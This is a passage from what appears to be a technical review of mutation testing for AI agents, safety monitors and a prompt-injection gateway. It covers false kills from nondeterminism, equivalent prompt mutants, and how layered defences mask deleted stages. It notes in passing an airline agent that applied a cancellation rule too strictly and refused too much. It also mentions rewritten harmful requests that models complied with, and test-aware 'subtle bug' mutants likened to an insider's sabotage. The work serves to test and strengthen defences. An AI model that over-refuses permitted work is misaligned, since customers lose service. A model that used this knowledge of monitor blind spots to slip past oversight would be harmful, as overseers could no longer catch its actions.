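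If the testers had not made the first mutant, this fault would be uncoupled under Just and colleagues' definition, but two of the remaining three mutants would still be coupled under Wang and colleagues' definition. The result under Just and colleagues' definition also depends on which tests the suite already has. If the suite had no test that deletes seven files, adding the single deletion would newly kill the ten-file mutant, and the fault would count as coupled after all. A coupling rate therefore needs a stated definition, just as a mutation score needs a kill criterion.

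The 9.92 percent figure also depends on the choice of mutants. About a fifth of them did not compile and so could not be tested, and excluding them raises the share to 12.5 percent. A single operator, which replaces a method's return value, produced 58 percent of all the mutants. But Gay and Salahirad mutated only the lines that the repair had changed, where a close match is most likely, and still found no close match for almost half of the faults.

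Mutation operators that insert logical conditions or replace returned values with closely related ones had fairly high coupling to real faults, while changes to arithmetic had no predictable relation to them. Just and colleagues likewise found that real faults were more often coupled to mutants that changed conditions and comparisons or deleted statements. This is mildly encouraging for monitors, since written rules consist largely of conditions and comparisons. Gay and Salahirad suggest dropping operators with a poor record on known faults, which would have removed 81 percent of the mutants in their experiment.

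People who use mutants to choose between testing methods can also pick the wrong one. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared eight ways of ordering tests to find faults sooner, using the same 357 real faults. On average, the methods scored about 20 percent better on mutants than on real faults. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers removed trivial and redundant mutants, but the method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults. A red team that uses mutants to decide which attacks to run first could likewise choose an order that is not the best for finding real faults.

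### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that fixed operators cannot produce, such as a call to the wrong function. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025), in *LLMorpheus*, replace part of a program with a placeholder and prompt a model for faulty code to fill it. In one of their examples, which resembles a permission fault in an agent, a library for compressing folders required write permission for folders it only needed to read. Their tool generated a similar mistake on the same line, which a standard JavaScript tool could not do.

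For each of four real bugs, Tip and colleagues obtained a mutant that was either identical to the bug or made the same tests fail. These four cases don't show how common such mutants are.

Wang and colleagues made the larger comparison, using 851 real Java bugs. They counted a bug as detected if at least one mutant reproduced the test failures the bug caused. Their best method gave a model six examples of real bugs from another collection before asking it for mutants.

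| Source of mutants | Bugs detected | Coupled mutants | Strongly coupled mutants | Average overlap | Mutation score of the same developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with examples | 91.1% | 50.8% | 11.2% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, with examples | 90.8% | 49.5% | 6.2% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Major, a rule-based tool | 66.9% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| PIT, a rule-based tool | 40.1% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 0.23 | 0.54 |

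The language models' mutants corresponded to many more of the bugs than the rule-based tools' mutants did, but an individual mutant was not much more likely to be a close copy of a bug. DeepSeek-V3's share of strongly coupled mutants was only slightly higher than those of the rule-based tools, and GPT-4o mini's was lower. The number of mutants alone does not explain the wider coverage, since PIT made about ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 and detected the fewest bugs.

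The models might have remembered bugs from their training data, so Wang and colleagues included 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. GPT-4o's mutants detected 85 percent of these, compared with 56 percent for Major, so memory cannot explain the whole advantage. But about a quarter of the models' mutants did not compile, and 7 or 8 percent were duplicates.

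In the last column of the table, developers' tests scored 0.52 on Major's mutants and 0.75 on DeepSeek-V3's, although the tests had not changed. A team that wants to certify a suite could therefore report a much higher score by switching from fixed operators to a language model, without improving its tests. It should rescore its old suite with the new mutants before claiming progress.

Models can also make mutants that are deliberately hard to kill. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five models a short program and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that the tests would miss. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check whether each mutant was a real fault. On one set of problems, 87.7 percent of the mutants passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, compared with 12.2 percent when the models had not seen the tests and 4.4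 percent for a rule-based tool. On a second set, the figures were 79.1, 23.0 and 5.7 percent.

This is a promising way to find gaps in an attack suite, but it doesn't show whether the faults resemble those that people make. A score based on such mutants would be low almost by design, because the model selected each one to survive. The mutants are closer to what a malicious insider who had read the test suite would plant than to a careless engineer's mistakes.

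*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) trains models on mutants that are coupled to real bugs, meaning that at least one test that reveals the bug also kills the mutant. Researchers would need a collection of real monitor faults before they could do the same for monitors.

### What a study of agents would need

A search found no measurements of coupling between mutants and real faults in AI agents, though it could have missed some, particularly for monitors. The operators researchers use for agents are therefore plausible guesses about which tests will matter. The issue reports that Kahani and Bagherzadeh drew on could start a catalogue of real faults. In *AgentAssay*, each operator changes exactly one part of the agent, whereas a real update might change the prompt and the tools together.

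The closest evidence is Ahmed and colleagues' study of neural-network classifiers, in which even the better mutants matched real faults poorly. Mutants of written rules and permissions should match them more closely. There are only a few ways to get a permission list wrong, so a mutant can be identical to the real mistake, and any test that kills it will also catch that mistake. A prompt can go wrong in far more ways, and a deleted sentence may be a poor substitute for an ambiguous one. Until someone measures these differences, it would be sensible to trust scores most for permissions, less for prompts, and least for changes to a model's weights.

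A company could copy the design that Just and colleagues used. It would select past repairs to its agents' prompts, permissions and monitors where it can restore the faulty version and has a transcript that reveals the fault. It would then mutate both the faulty and repaired versions and check whether that transcript kills any mutant that the old suite missed. To avoid tailoring the mutation operators to the faults used to test them, it could derive the operators from older repairs and measure coupling on newer ones.

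Many repairs would be unusable. Just and colleagues kept only 30 percent of the fixes they started with, and faults in agents are harder to work with because they may not appear on every run. A small catalogue also gives an imprecise estimate. If 22 of 30 faults had a coupled mutant, the rate would be 73 percent, as in the Java programs, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 56 to 86 percent. Companies would probably have to pool their records to compare operators or types of monitor.

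The catalogue would also be biased towards faults that somebody noticed. Users usually complain when a program crashes, but there may be no sign that anything went wrong when a monitor misses a harmful action. The recorded faults could then be the easiest to catch, so mutants might look like better stand-ins than they are. Reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor let through would add some of the unnoticed faults, but it would take a lot of staff time if harmful actions are rare.

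## Telling a real change from random behaviour

Mutation scores and coupling rates depend on knowing which tests killed which mutants. This is usually easy in ordinary software, because a program gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. But an agent may call a different tool on a second run, and a monitor built on a language model may flag a transcript on one run and not on the next. A tester who compares one run of the original with one run of a mutant can therefore record a kill that the mutation did not cause.

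Such false kills raise the score, so random behaviour makes a suite look more thorough than it is. *FlakiMe* (2019) describes the same effect in ordinary programs with flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. If a flaky test passes on the original program but fails by chance on a mutant that would otherwise have survived, that mutant is counted as killed.

### How much identical runs differ

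In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each of twelve set-ups. Nothing changed between the ten runs of a set-up, yet its best and worst total scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average run, but it solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and only 15.5 percent in all five. The variation on individual tasks matters more for mutation analysis, because a single test can kill a mutant.

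Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. One reason, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), is that providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and so the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards may depend on that word.

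Monitors can also give different verdicts on the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the model's usual verdict on that pair. The answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied, so a monitor judging clear-cut attacks should be steadier. The rate also varied widely between pairs. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about 30 percent of the pairs, but on another 28 percent it departed from its usual verdict more than a fifth of the time.

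Random changes in verdict seem to occur mostly in borderline cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judge changed its verdict on about 3 percent of one set of answers over five passes, and it gave all of those answers an average probability close to 50 percent. This is a problem for red teams, because the attacks that best reveal a slightly weakened monitor are the ones the original monitor only just flags.

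### Majority votes

The simplest defence is to repeat each test and take a vote, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh did with three runs. Suppose an unchanged system departs from its usual behaviour 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least two of three runs depart is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A suite kills a mutant if any of its tests does, so a false-kill rate that is low for one test can be high for the whole suite. If each of 50 independent tests has a 2.8 percent chance of a false kill, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁵⁰, or about 76 percent. Most mutants that changed nothing would then be recorded as killed.

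False kills are more likely when the variation is concentrated in some of the tests. If half of the 50 tests never vary and the other half depart from their usual result 20 percent of the time, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance of a false kill rises to 94 percent. Removing or rewriting the few least stable tests may therefore help more than repeating all of them.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduced the problem by running only the tests connected to the part they had changed. Their 29,601 runs come to about nine tests per mutant, if that total includes three runs of the original for each test. At the same 10 percent rate, nine tests would kill an unchanged workflow about 23 percent of the time. They mention a remaining rate of false kills but do not report it, so the true figure could be higher or lower. They also reused each test's three original runs for every mutant. If two of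 those runs showed the same unusual behaviour, that test would record kills against nearly every mutant it ran on.

A majority vote can also miss real changes. Suppose a mutation lowers the chance that a monitor flags an attack from 90 to 70 percent. The table compares several rules, assuming the original monitor misses each attack 10 percent of the time and testers know its usual verdict.

| Rule for each test | False kill by one test | False kill by any of 50 tests | Chance of detecting the fall on one test |
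|---|---|---|---|
| One run differs | 10% | 99% | 30% |
| Two of three runs differ | 2.8% | 76% | 22% |
| Six of eleven runs differ | 0.03% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Significance test at 5%, 62 runs per version | 5% | 92% | 80% |
| Significance test at 0.1%, 135 runs per version | 0.1% | 5% | 80% |

Adding runs to the vote nearly eliminates false kills but makes the vote worse at detecting this mutant. A monitor that flags an attack 70 percent of the time still flags it in most runs, so a longer vote is more likely to count the attack as flagged. Yagubyan found that eleven votes were needed on average to match a judge's 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time. Repeated votes like these help establish the usual verdict but won't show that it has become less dependable. Voting works best for mutations that change behaviour almost completely, such as removing a handoff that an agent always used.

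### Comparing rates

To detect a partial change, testers need to compare how often the original and the mutant pass. If the rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 90 to 70 percent, n is 62. *AgentAssay* gives a one-sided formula, which needs only about 47 runs because it tests only for a fall. Testers need the two-sided version if they also use strengthened mutants, which flag more than the original.

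*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 20 to 50 runs for regression tests. By the same calculation, 20 runs would detect this fall only about 35 percent of the time, and 50 runs about 71 percent. A mutant may therefore survive because there were too few runs rather than because the suite lacks a test.

*AgentAssay* counts a mutant as killed if, on any test scenario, one of three things happens:

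- The overall verdict changes. The possible verdicts are pass, fail and inconclusive.
- The pass rate changes by at least a set minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The distribution of outputs or of some other feature of the runs changes significantly.

The minimum difference in the second condition is sensible, because with enough runs even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. The first condition is riskier, because it can count random variation as a kill. In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs at least 180 successes in 200 runs to pass at a threshold of 85 percent, and otherwise the verdict is inconclusive or worse. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would pass in roughly half of such batches. Two batches from an unchanged agent would therefore disagree about half the time, and the definition, taken literally, would count each disagreement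 as a kill. Requiring a change from pass to fail would avoid most of these false kills.

The third condition needs a control experiment. *AgentAssay* reports that comparing run features, such as tool use, length and cost, detected behavioural changes with 86 percent power, while comparing pass rates detected none. But every agent in that comparison passed every time, and the paper leaves experiments with planted regressions to future work. Without them, it is hard to tell how many of the detections were false alarms.

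Testers also need to correct for the number of tests. *AgentAssay* applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction to verdicts on whole suites, though its definition of a kill does not mention it. Applied to kills, the correction would require the smallest of 50 p-values to be below 0.05/50, or 0.001. This keeps the chance of a false kill across the whole suite at or below 5 percent, but it raises the number of runs per version from 62 to 135, or to 103 if only nine tests are relevant to each mutant. *UAMTERS* (2026), which mutates vision models in robots, also counts a mutant as killed if any one test shows a significant difference, so it would benefit from the same correction.

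These numbers are far beyond what most agent experiments can afford. Repeating the study by Kahani and Bagherzadeh with 62 runs in place of three would take about 612,000 agent runs. There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- A sequential test checks the results after each run and stops once they are clear. *AgentAssay* reports a saving of 78 percent compared with a fixed 100 runs, although agents that pass every time are an easy case.
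- To test a monitor, a team can record the agent's transcripts once and rerun only the monitor. This removes the agent's random behaviour as well as most of the expense.
- If the mutation changes only a threshold, recorded suspicion scores are enough, and any difference in the verdict for the same score comes from the mutation.

### Running the original against itself

The calculations so far assume that tests are independent and that the team knows how often each test's result varies. A control run avoids both assumptions. The team runs the original a second time and applies the complete kill rule to the new results as if they came from a mutant. Any kill is false, because the original has not changed.

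Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this control to DeepCrime's kill rule, which requires both a p-value below 0.05 and a difference of at least half a standard deviation. They trained 200 copies of an unmutated network that recognises handwritten digits, divided them into two groups, and repeatedly compared 20 copies from one group with 20 from the other. The rule misclassified the unmutated network as a mutant in 6 percent of these comparisons.

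Tambon and colleagues also made real mutants by removing training data. Removing about 3 percent of the data led to a kill in 13 percent of comparisons, removing 9 percent in 45 percent, and removing 31 percent in all of them. For the weaker mutants, two testers using the same test set could easily reach opposite results. The researchers therefore recommend estimating the probability of a kill, and *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) uses such probabilities for individual tests. These estimates still need a control, because a kill probability of 13 percent means much less if comparing the original with itself also produces a kill 6 percent of the time.

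A team can use the control to correct its score roughly. If k is the share of mutants recorded as killed and f is the false-kill rate, the share killed because of a real change is about

(k − f) / (1 − f).

With a recorded score of 0.80 and a false-kill rate of 0.76, the corrected score is 0.17. The formula assumes that chance kills are equally likely for every mutant, which may be wrong if some mutations make the system more erratic.

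The control also has to be large enough. If 20 independent comparisons produce no false kills, the true false-kill rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 comparisons with no false kills. Smaller controls can still give a useful warning, as in *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), where an unchanged coding agent solved 14 tasks in one run and 16 in the next. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates the noise in each baseline from three runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

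### Seven defects in an airline agent

Yadav's study of the airline agent shows how a rule meant to prevent false kills can hide real ones. The study compared 50 hand-written tasks with 90 scenarios generated by a language model, which extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each. Another model played both the agent and the customer, and judged the conversations that had no automatic check.

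Yadav set the ten-point detection rule before the experiment, and also required a 95 percent bootstrap interval for the fall to exclude zero. To calculate the interval, a program drew 2,000 random samples of scenarios from the suite, allowing repeats within each sample, and calculated the fall in each. Each scenario ran only once with the original agent and once with each defect.

The "limit" columns below show the largest fall that the defect could cause through the scenarios known to involve it.

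| Planted defect | Hand-written: change in points | Limit | Generated: change in points | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | +6 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Reverse a condition in the policy | −6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the cancellation tool | +4 | 6 | −8 | 9 |
| Rename a tool's parameter | −12 | – | −10 | – |
| Always transfer to a human | +2 | 10 | −14 | 10 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | −14 | – | −2 | 49 |
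| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | +8 | – | +4 | – |

Only the forced transfers on the generated suite met both conditions. Two falls on the hand-written suite were larger than ten points, but their intervals included zero. The intervals on that suite were about 15 points either way, so a defect that truly lowered the pass rate by 15 points would have been detected only about half the time. On the generated suite, the renamed parameter lowered the pass rate by exactly ten points, which just missed the threshold.

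The generated suite's result depends on that threshold. At five points, the suite would also have detected the renamed parameter, and at 15 points it would have detected nothing. The hand-written suite detected nothing at any of the three thresholds.

### The most a defect can do to an average

The limit follows from a simple count. Suppose a suite has N scenarios and the original passes b of those that involve the faulty part. The defect cannot make a scenario fail if it was already failing, and it should not affect scenarios that never use that part. At worst, all b successes become failures, so the most the defect can take off the suite's pass rate is

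b/N.

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks needed the cancellation tool, and the original agent passed three of them. Failures on these tasks could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 3/50, or six points, which is less than the ten-point drop that counts as a detection. A team could have known before removing the tool that the affected tasks could not trigger a detection. Of the five defects whose scenarios Yadav could trace, four could lower the pass rate by at most ten points on either suite.

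Making a suite broader lowers the limit. If the team adds 100 tasks unrelated to cancellations, the limit for the missing tool falls from 3/50 to 3/150, or two percentage points. A ten-point rule can detect a fault only if more than a tenth of the suite's scenarios both involve the faulty part and pass before the fault is introduced. If each scenario involves only one part, at most nine parts can meet this condition, and a suite that covers 30 requirements equally can't meet it for any of them.

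An attack suite's overall block rate can hide a real change in the monitor. Suppose a suite has 200 attacks, four of which test the backup rule, and the monitor flags them all. If an update deletes the rule, the monitor misses all four, but the block rate falls by only two percentage points. The results on those four attacks show the fault much more clearly. If the original monitor missed each one 5 percent of the time, independently, it would miss all four by chance about six times in a million.

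The limit applies only to effects on the traced scenarios. The observed change can exceed it through random variation or because a defect affects scenarios nobody linked to it. Without its cancellation tool, the agent lost three successes but gained five among the other 43 tasks, so its total rose by two. Random variation probably explains this rise. If those 43 tasks were coin flips, a shift of four or five between two runs would be normal. In a follow-up with a retail agent, removing another tool caused all six tasks that could fail to fail, yet the total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

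### Scoring only the affected scenarios

Yadav then applied the same detection rule to only the scenarios that involved each defect. For the missing cancellation tool, the average fell by 43 points on the hand-written tasks and 67 on the generated ones, and both intervals excluded zero. For the missing retail tool, it also fell by 43 points. This method detected all three cases that the whole-suite averages had missed.

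In three further runs of each of the seven airline tasks, the measured fall in pass rate was 14 points, down from 43. The original agent passed only three of its 21 attempts, all on the same task, and the agent without the tool passed none. On its own, a difference that small is not statistically significant. The fault is still certain, because an agent cannot complete a task that requires a tool it lacks. Checking the logs for successful cancellations would test for that fault better than the pass rate does.

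The bootstrap did not reveal this because it resampled tasks rather than rerunning them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a new coding agent improved on an old one by 4.1 points, which was 2.9 standard deviations above run-to-run noise on the same tasks. But the gain missed the researchers' threshold for significance when they resampled the software projects the tasks came from. Resampling helps testers judge whether a result would hold for other tasks, but they have to rerun the same tests to decide whether a fixed suite would detect a mutant again.

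Scoring by affected scenario did not help with every defect. Reversing a policy condition lowered scores by seven points on the relevant hand-written tasks but did not lower them on the generated ones. Deleting the cancellation rule raised scores by 31 points on the 13 relevant hand-written tasks, because the original agent had been applying it too strictly and refusing too much. A regression check that flags only falls in score would miss this change, but a mutation analysis that counts any difference would record a kill.

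Forced transfers were hard to assign to particular scenarios. They raised the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36 to 84 percent, including many with no stated connection to transfers. The generated scenarios that mentioned transfers showed a fall of 11 points on their own, with an interval that touched zero, so the whole suite was more informative here. The size of the fall also depended on the grader. Automatic checks of the final records showed a fall of 7 points for the airline and none for the retailer, while a language-model judge reading the conversations found falls of 22 and 20. An agent that immediately transferred the customer could still pass the automatic check when the right outcome was to leave the records unchanged.

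Yadav introduced the narrower scores after seeing the main results, and the study has only one version of most defects. A team that adopts the method should decide which tests belong to each mutant before running any. Otherwise, it could keep choosing subsets until one shows a difference. The team could also assign tests by behaviour, such as whether the agent transfers a customer or calls a certain tool. Yadav proposes this for faults like the forced transfers but has not tested it.

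## Mutants that change the wording but not the behaviour

Equivalent mutants, such as the weakened credential rule in the four-rule example, survive every test and lower the score unless testers exclude them from the denominator. They are harder to recognise in a monitor that follows a written prompt, because many wording changes have little or no effect on its verdicts.

### Why equivalence is undecidable

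No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant of every program. Suppose a program runs a search and applies a payment limit only when the search ends, and a mutant changes the limit. If the search never ends, neither version reaches the limit, so the mutant is equivalent; otherwise, the two versions treat some payments differently. A procedure that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore be used to determine whether any given search ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

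Individual cases are still often easy to judge. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025) checked 381 mutants by hand and found only ten where it wasn't obvious whether the mutant behaved differently from the original.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 4 and 39 percent of mutants in real software are equivalent. If nobody removes them, a suite that kills every other mutant scores 0.96 at the low end of that range and 0.61 at the high end. This matters most when a team compares scores across systems or sets a threshold. If two suites are scored on the same mutants, their ranking doesn't change, because the same equivalent mutants lower both scores.

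Testers can also exclude too many mutants. *STMutants* (2026), a collection of mutants for industrial control programs, excludes a mutant as equivalent if no test in the suite distinguishes it from the original. Taken literally, this rule excludes every survivor, so any suite that kills at least one mutant scores 1.00. Hill handled exclusions in a way that readers can check, excluding three of the 146 refusal statements in a later version of the verifier and giving the denominator as 143. Even if all three exclusions were mistaken, they would have raised the score by only about 2 percent.

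### What equivalence means for a prompt

Because a language model's verdicts vary between runs, a definition for prompts has to compare probabilities. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) treats a prompt as producing a probability distribution of outputs for each query, and calls two prompts functionally equivalent if they lead to comparable behaviour on the task. For a monitor with two possible verdicts, this can be more exact. Let p(x) be the chance that the monitor flags transcript x with the original prompt, and q(x) the chance with the mutated prompt. The two prompts are

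- equivalent if p(x) = q(x) for every relevant transcript x;
- nearly equivalent if |p(x) − q(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a stated set of transcripts, where ε is a stated tolerance.

Exact equivalence is too strict to be useful. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording of the question raised the share of "yes" answers from 0.870 to 0.948. By the formula for comparing two rates, a test with 212 runs of each version would detect this difference 80 percent of the time. Detecting it would be a valid kill, because the behaviour changed, but few people would want a test for it.

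Acharyya and colleagues propose using harmless rewordings to decide how much change to tolerate. The user writes several versions of a question that should mean the same thing, and the tester estimates the model's rate for each. The test reports a difference only if a new version's rate is more than a threshold away from the closest harmless version's rate. Suppose a monitor flags a transcript at rates of 86, 88, 90, 91 and 94 percent under its original prompt and four harmless rewordings. A mutant with a rate of 84 percent is two points from the nearest of these, and one with a rate of 70 percent is 16 points away. With a threshold of five points, only the 70 percent mutant counts as changed.

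The results depend on which rewordings are chosen. If one of them accidentally weakens the monitor, every mutant that weakens it to a similar degree will look harmless. Adding more rewordings without more runs of each also makes the test less sensitive, because a poorly estimated rate is more likely to be close to the mutant's rate by chance.

A team can test whether the original and mutated prompts are nearly equivalent on a fixed set of transcripts, but not whether they are equivalent on all inputs. The test takes many more runs than most teams would use to look for a kill. If both prompts truly flag a transcript 90 percent of the time, showing that their rates differ by no more than five percentage points takes about 617 runs of each, with a 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of success. That number is for a single transcript, and the result does not extend to transcripts outside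 the set, where an attacker may well look.

### Rewording, duplicating and deleting a rule

*AgentAssay* has four mutation operators for prompts, which replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or remove an instruction. According to the paper, a well-designed agent should be robust to minor changes such as synonyms and reordering but sensitive to a missing instruction. A surviving synonym mutant therefore usually indicates that the agent is robust, and counting it in the denominator lowers the test suite's score because of that robustness. It would be better to report synonym and reordering mutants separately as a test of robustness, and to base the mutation score on changes that should affect the agent's behaviour.

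Whether a change matters still depends on the transcripts. The rates below are invented and describe a monitor whose prompt contains the four rules from the earlier example.

| Change to the prompt | Transcript | Original flags | Mutant flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deletion" of a backup becomes "removal" | Deletes one backup file | 95% | 94% |
| Same change | Moves a backup to another folder | 4% | 41% |
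| One of two copies of the backup rule goes | Deletes one backup file | 95% | 93% |
| The credential rule goes | Copies the whole password store | 99% | 98% |
| Same change | Reads one password for a test account | 80% | 35% |

With a tolerance of five points, the reworded rule is nearly equivalent to the original on deletions, but not when the test set also includes transcripts in which an agent moves a backup. Moving a backup may be ordinary work, so a harmless transcript of an agent doing this would kill the mutant, but another attack would not.

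If a program makes the same check twice, removing either copy doesn't change its behaviour. Repeating a rule in a prompt may make the model follow it slightly more reliably, so a prompt with one copy removed is perhaps only nearly equivalent. In both cases, deleting one copy at a time doesn't show whether the suite tests the rule. To find out, a tester needs to delete both copies in the same mutant.

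Deleting the credential rule produces a nearly equivalent mutant on obvious thefts because the model learned in training that copying a password store is suspicious. It probably did not learn that this company also forbids reading passwords for test accounts, and it could not have learned a $1,000 payment limit. Deleting a company-specific rule is therefore less likely to produce an equivalent mutant than deleting a rule that matches common sense. Equivalence also depends on the particular combination of prompt and model. If the company switches to a smaller model that needs the instruction, the same deletion becomes a real fault.

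Comparing written specifications can be misleading for agents too. Kahani and Bagherzadeh sorted their mutants by whether the list of items to test had changed. The list stays the same when a tool starts to fail or an agent loses its instructions, so these mutants would look equivalent in a comparison of specifications. Running the agents killed many of them. A few changes did have no effect. In the airline workflow, the two specialists had identical prompts, so swapping them produced the same workflow and the researchers made no mutant. They left any other equivalent mutants to a manual audit.

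### Rewritten attacks that are no longer attacks

An equivalent mutant leaves behaviour unchanged when the tester meant to change it. Fuzzers that rewrite attacks can cause the opposite problem by removing harmful content the tester meant to keep. For example, if a rewrite turns an $8,000 payment into one of $800, the monitor should let it pass.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* shows how much this can distort results. The researchers made 1,836 rewrites of harmful requests and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic judges found 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with the rewrite. Three people then checked each case:

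- In 159 cases, the rewrite had lost the harmful intent.
- In 88 it had kept the intent. In the other 65, the reviewers found it unclear or could not agree.
- In only 19 of the 312 had the rewrite kept the intent and the model truly complied.

Bad rewrites were much less common overall. In a separate sample of 150, 134 had kept the harmful intent. Bad rewrites are overrepresented among the apparent failures because a model readily complies with a harmless request and usually refuses a harmful one. Suppose a fuzzer produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 107 are harmless, and the monitor passes all the harmless ones and misses 2 percent of the attacks. It will let through 107 harmless transcripts and about 18 attacks, so 86 percent of its apparent misses are correct decisions. This share grows as the monitor misses fewer attacks.

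Automatic filters had already removed ungrammatical rewrites and, in most cases, those too far from the original in meaning, so a similarity score is not enough. A program can check whether a payment still exceeds the limit, but when an attack depends on what a person intends, someone has to read at least the transcripts that got through. The reviewers agreed only moderately, which suggests allowing an "unclear" label.

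A harmless rewrite that is still labelled as an attack also distorts the mutation score. The original monitor doesn't flag it, so it can kill only strengthened mutants. Each kill then looks like evidence that the stricter rule would catch a missed attack, when the rule would actually block harmless work. Correcting the label makes the transcript a useful harmless test.

### The BARBICAN gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured how far the other layers of a monitor can mask a change to one of them. Their subject was BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built. They first released the study in October 2026 and later added the mutation analysis. BARBICAN stands between an agent and its tools and looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It has four documented tiers:

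- Fixed text patterns detect known signs of an attack.
- A semantic stage scores how closely an input resembles known categories of attack.
- A calibration stage sets one threshold for review and a higher one for blocking.
- A small neural classifier, the arbitrator, judges the inputs that fall between the two thresholds.

The gateway is fail-closed, meaning it blocks an input if the case remains unresolved. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran it on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The earlier stages sent 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, almost 97 percent of them attacks. The arbitrator classified 1,342 prompts as harmless, but the gateway released only 12 of them, because a harmless verdict takes effect only if it meets further conditions.

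Researchers often measure what a stage contributes by deleting it and counting the decisions that change. But deleting the arbitrator also requires deciding what happens to the inputs it would have judged. The alternative is to keep the stage and fix its verdict at "attack" or "harmless" for every input.

| Change to the arbitrator | What happens to its inputs | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
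| Delete it and fail open | The gateway treats them as allowed, though a later check blocks most of them again | 674 |
| Delete it and fail closed | They stay under review without a verdict, and some pass the release rules | 135 |
| Delete it and use the gateway's own fallback | The gateway treats them as attacks | 12 |
| Always answer "attack" | The gateway blocks them all | 12 |
| Always answer "harmless" | The gateway releases every input that its rules permit | 140 |

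The size of the deletion effect therefore varies by a factor of 56 depending on what "delete" means. Replacing the arbitrator with a fixed verdict avoids this ambiguity. Comparing the results for the two possible verdicts shows which inputs the arbitrator can affect, because the gateway would release those inputs after a harmless verdict and block them after an attack verdict. There were 12 + 140 = 152 such inputs, and all of them were attacks, so a perfect arbitrator would have made no more correct decisions than one that always answered "attack".

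If a stage can affect b harmless inputs and m attacks, it can make at most b more correct decisions than a stage that always answers "attack", and at most m more than one that always answers "harmless". Its advantage over the better of these two fixed answers is therefore at most the smaller of b and m. With 30 harmless inputs and 200 attacks, even a perfect classifier would make only 30 more correct decisions than a stage that always answers "attack".

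Two further experiments are consistent with this limit. In the first, the researchers corrected a wrong setting that had badly garbled the text the arbitrator read. This raised the arbitrator's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, from 0.39 to 0.86. But the gateway caught 41 fewer attacks, because the better classifier labelled inputs "harmless" more often and the only inputs it could release were attacks. In the second, the researchers replaced the arbitrator with a stronger public classifier, which correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them.

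For a red team, "delete one layer" is therefore an incomplete mutation operator until it specifies where that layer's traffic goes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined evaluations of 19 layered defences. In 16 of them, researchers measured the parts by removing or isolating them. Only one evaluation fully explained what happened to a removed stage's inputs, and none replaced a stage with a fixed verdict.

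In an earlier version of BARBICAN, the arbitrator could affect 4,735 inputs, 3,309 of them harmless. After the developers cleaned the gateway's memory of past attacks, the arbitrator could no longer affect any harmless inputs. A mutant of the arbitrator that mattered before this update made almost no useful difference after it.

### Three explanations of a surviving mutant

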